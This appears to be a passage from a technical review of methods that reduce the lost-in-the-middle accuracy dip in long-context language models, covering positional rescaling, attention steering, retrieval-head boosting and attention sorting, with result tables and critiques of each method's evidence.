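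The dip came closest to disappearing for Vicuna on the Google questions. Before calibration, the model showed strong primacy and little recency. Calibration lowered accuracy at the start by 5.5 points and barely changed it at the end. The harmful bias was therefore mainly toward the first document, which is hard to attribute to heads that attend to nearby text.

### Rescaling positions head by head

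The other repair, from a different paper with the same short title, *Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), changes the positions that RoPE encodes. Dividing every position by 1.5 gives a token 3,000 positions back the rotation that normally belongs to a token 2,000 positions back. Distant text is then encoded as if it were closer, which should weaken any decline in attention with distance.

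The first version of the method used the same factor in every head. The later version, Ms-PoE (multi-scale positional encoding), uses a different factor for each head. The table gives percent accuracy for Vicuna-7B with ten documents.

| Factor | Start | Middle | End | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every head | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 (unmodified) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 in every head | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 4.6 |
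| 2.5 in every head | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 to 1.8, assigned by Ms-PoE | 65.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 to 1.8, assigned at random | 64.5 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 10.0 |

With a factor of 0.5, which doubles every apparent distance, the model did 12 points better at the end than at the start. This is causal evidence that apparent distance contributes to recency. Larger factors made the dip smaller. At 2.5 it had almost gone, but this was because accuracy had fallen at both ends, and the middle was no better than in the unmodified model. Large factors produce closely spaced fractional positions that the model never saw in training, which may explain the general loss of accuracy.

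Zhang and colleagues based Ms-PoE on the observation that some heads' attention followed the right document when it was moved, while other heads attended to the start and end of the context wherever the document was. They wanted to leave the first kind mostly alone and change the second kind more. In each layer, they ranked the heads by the share of tokens that received at least three times the average attention. The head with the highest share got a factor of 1.2, the one with the lowest got 1.8, and the rest got evenly spaced factors in between.

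Assigning the same factors to heads at random made accuracy in the middle 8 points lower, which suggests that heads differ in how much rescaling they need. This evidence is less firm than it seems, because the random-assignment scores are all multiples of half a point, so the test may have used as few as 200 questions, and the researchers chose the range of factors on this same task. With a slightly wider range, from 1 to 2, accuracy in the middle was 57.0 percent, no better than before.

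The ranking also does not separate local heads from retrieval heads. In a context of 3,000 tokens, a local head that spreads its attention evenly over the latest 100 tokens gives each one 30 times the average attention, so its score is 100/3,000, or 3.3 percent. A retrieval head that puts all its weight on a ten-token passage scores 0.3 percent. Ms-PoE would therefore rank the local head as more position-aware and change it less.

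The gains were much larger on a lookup task with 50 pairs. Accuracy for the 30th pair rose from 8.0 to 75.0 percent, but using the same factor of 1.5 for every head already raised it to 61.4 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on distinguishing between heads. Across seven summarisation, question-answering and sorting tasks, Ms-PoE raised the average scores of six models by 0.6 to 3.8 points.

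### Steering attention towards chosen text

Later methods are more selective. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, looked for the heads in Llama-3.2-3B that gave the most attention to the relevant document while the model answered. Only 37 of the model's 672 heads gave that document more than a tenth of their attention.

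Researchers first told the model which document was right. In the selected heads, they raised that document's total attention weight to the power of 0.1, so that a weight of 0.20 became 0.85, and reduced the other weights to compensate. Doing this in 20 heads raised accuracy on the 20-document task from 59 to 91.6 percent. Almost eliminating attention to the right document in the same heads lowered accuracy to 32.0 percent, close to the 27.6 percent the model achieved without that document. A milder boost in up to 20 random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

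In practice, nobody can label the right document in advance. The researchers therefore trained two vectors for each head, one added to its queries and one to its keys, that increased attention to relevant text without a label. Adding these "focus directions" to 20 heads raised accuracy from 59.4 to 67.1 percent. Making them a little over three times as strong lowered accuracy to 45.8 percent, partly because attention to the most distracting document also rose.

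The extra attention came mainly from the attention sink, while attention to the wrong documents stayed the same or rose slightly. The heads had spare weight on the sink, whereas a repair might have been expected to take weight back from nearby documents if those documents had been drawing it away from the evidence. The accuracies are averages over five positions of the right document, so they do not show whether accuracy improved more in the middle than at the ends.

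Results on the broader HELMET benchmark were mixed. The researchers tried four settings, adding or subtracting the directions in either 10 or 20 heads, and 34 of 48 category averages improved under at least one of them. Testing four settings and counting the best one for each category makes some improvement likely by chance. On one hard needle test with 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48 to 63 percent.

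Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, tried to invert the U-shaped curve of accuracy by position. Their method, SEKA, changes the keys of tokens that a user has highlighted. To decide how to change them, they compared the keys of the same text when it was paired with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. In some heads, the keys shifted in a consistent direction. SEKA strengthens the part of a highlighted token's key that lies along such directions, which raises the token's attention score.

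Li and colleagues ran the test on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using contexts of 30 passages. Highlighting passages 5 to 25 turned the dip in accuracy into a peak. Highlighting every passage made the dip slightly deeper, because accuracy rose most at the ends. In Qwen3-8B, they also flattened the curve without losing much accuracy at the ends by highlighting the middle in only 41 or 48 of the model's 288 sets of keys.

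This is good evidence that attention scores can control which positions a model uses, but weak evidence about why the middle was at a disadvantage, because the researchers supplied the preference for the middle. The same method could presumably create a peak at passage 3. Highlighting every passage is closer to a test of general improvement in attention, and it did not close the gap between the middle and the ends.

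### Letting retrieval heads guide the others

A model's own retrieval heads can identify relevant text in place of labels or highlights. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew, single-step accuracy fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. The retrieval heads still usually ranked the correct link in the top 5 percent, but the weight they gave it fell sharply. The researchers conclude that the heads had found the link but its signal had become too diluted.

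DySCO strengthens this signal each time the model generates a token:

1. It runs the model up to the middle layers and averages the attention of the retrieval heads, with some weight on the averages from previous steps.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95 or 97.5 percent of that attention, up to 8,192 tokens.
3. It runs the whole model with a fixed bonus added to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head.

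Adding log β to a token's attention score multiplies its contribution to the softmax sum by β. If the evidence contributes 148 and the other tokens 10,000, setting β = 2 for the evidence raises its attention weight from 0.015 to 0.029.

DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's scores on 128,000-token inputs by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long real documents, and by 3.5 points on a test of finding one conversation among many similar ones. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46 to 52 percent on questions that require combining facts from two passages. The table compares Qwen3-8B's results with different ways of choosing the tokens.

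| Tokens chosen by | Path task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified) | 19 | 43.4 |
| Random heads | 20 | 47.0 |
| Retrieval heads, once at the start | 23 | 47.5 |
| Retrieval heads, at every step | 33 | 51.2 |

On the path task, the gain depended almost entirely on using retrieval heads and updating the choice. On LongBench v2, using random heads produced nearly half the gain, so part of the benefit came from concentrating attention on whatever already received a lot of it.

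Ye and colleagues designed DySCO to reduce the losses that come with longer inputs, and they note that the lost-in-the-middle effect is less pronounced in modern models. DySCO boosts attention to relevant tokens at any distance, including recent ones, so a gain could mean that the original loss came from dilution, competing passages or a preference for nearby text.

Training can strengthen retrieval heads permanently. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, January 2026) introduced RetMask, which has a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads masked, and then trains it to prefer the normal answers. The requests averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the training included hardly any long contexts.

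Masking retrieval heads to produce the worse answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's average HELMET score at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7. Masking random heads instead raised it to 47.0, and taking the worse answers from a smaller model raised it to 47.5, so about half of the gain did not require targeting retrieval heads. The largest relative improvements were in citing sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, and ranking passages, from 13.7 to 18.2. Simple recall was already at 95 percent and barely changed.

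Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B rose from 44.7 to 45.6 at the same length, a slightly smaller gain than with random masking, and the two Olmo-3 models gained about half a point at 64,000 tokens. Ma and Okazaki suggest that these models spread retrieval over more heads, so masking the strongest ones produces less contrast. After training, the copying scores of Llama's masked heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for its other heads. General abilities mostly held up, although Olmo-3-Instruct's score on a maths test fell from 87 to 83 percent.

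### Moving the documents instead

Attention sorting moves documents to the positions where the model uses them best, without changing the model itself. In *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) gave models based on Llama-2 about 180 short biographies, or 30,000 tokens, from SynthWiki, a dataset they created. The models attended most to the last documents, but at any given position, the relevant document received much more attention than a distractor did.

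One method measures attention to each document as the model generates its first token, then reorders the documents so that those with the most attention come last. One round may not be enough, because a relevant document near the start receives more attention than its neighbours but perhaps less than a distractor near the end, so it may move only to the middle. It receives more attention there and can move further in the next round. Repeated sorting more than doubled the accuracy of the two models with the strongest recency bias.

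Sorting uses the model's position preference instead of removing it, and it depends on the model recognising the right document. In a comparison by Hsieh and colleagues with 20 documents, sorting raised Tulu's average accuracy on SynthWiki from 78.8 to 94.2 percent. On the Google questions, where the distractors resemble the right document more closely, it lowered the average from 46.3 to 44.6 percent. Accuracy on those questions became nearly equal across positions, mainly because it fell by 11 points when the right document was at the start.

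Peysakhovich and Lerer suggested that correcting attention scores for position might make repeated sorting unnecessary. Tang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (June 2026), using an automated research system that ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. The system estimated the usual attention at each position from the documents that received little attention, assuming that nearly all of them were irrelevant. It then subtracted that estimate from each document's attention, or divided the attention by it, and sorted the documents once. The table gives percent accuracy on 600 SynthWiki examples of about 28,000 tokens.

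| Sorting | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| Once | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| Once, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five times | 95.5 | 70.7 |

In the first model, one ordinary sort already put the right document almost at the end, which left nothing to correct. In the second model, which has a severe recency bias, the correction closed only 37 percent of the gap between one sort and five. Even that figure may be too high, because the system's settings were chosen using the test examples.

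One possible reason is that a correction can remove an average difference between positions but cannot restore a signal that was too weak to measure. Suppose distractors near the start receive 1 unit of attention, give or take 0.5, and the right document there receives 1.5. After correction, the right document looks no different from a distractor that happened to receive 1.5. A second round of sorting measures the document's attention again from a better position, where the difference may be clear. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

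### Why a repair may not identify the cause

Raising attention on the evidence can help even when no position preference was reducing it. In the first softmax example, the evidence had a weight of 0.13 without a bonus for nearby tokens and 0.08 with one. Tripling the evidence's contribution raises these weights to 0.31 and 0.21. Removing the bonus would help only in the second case.

In the experiment with labelled documents by Zhu and colleagues, the model answered 84.7 percent of questions correctly when it received only the right document. It answered 91.6 percent correctly when it received all 20 documents with a strong attention boost to the right one. A context with one document has no middle and no competing documents, so the boost must have done more than undo the harm from either.

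The methods also differ in which heads they change, and none of them selects heads for reading nearby text.

| Method | What changes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | All heads in the last half of the layers | About one extra pass per document position |
| Ms-PoE | All heads, by different factors | Almost none |
| Focus directions | 10 or 20 heads that attend to the right document | Training two vectors per head |
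| SEKA | Sets of keys that respond to relevance | 0.03 seconds per prompt of about 4,400 tokens |
| DySCO | All heads | About 60 percent more computation per generated token, or 4 to 6 percent in total for 8,000 tokens after a 128,000-token input |
| RetMask | The model's weights | Training on 294,000 examples |
| Attention sorting | The order of the documents | Up to five rounds of sorting and answering |

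SEAL has the same limitation because it adjusts every head in the model. When a method changes hundreds of heads, a gain could come from local heads that read farther back, retrieval heads that concentrate their attention better, or later heads that receive a cleaner input.

Uniform rescaling of positions depends least on content of these changes, because it needs no estimate of which text is relevant. On the document task, it raised accuracy in the middle by at most 2.6 points, which could be chance with 500 questions. On the lookup task, a factor of 1.5 raised accuracy by 53 points for the 30th pair, compared with 28 for the last pair and 4 for the first. Apparent distance evidently mattered in that task, but rescaling altered both the retrieval heads and the local heads, so the result does not show which were responsible. A more precise test would rescale positions only in heads measured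 to put a high share of their attention on nearby text, with matched random heads as a control.
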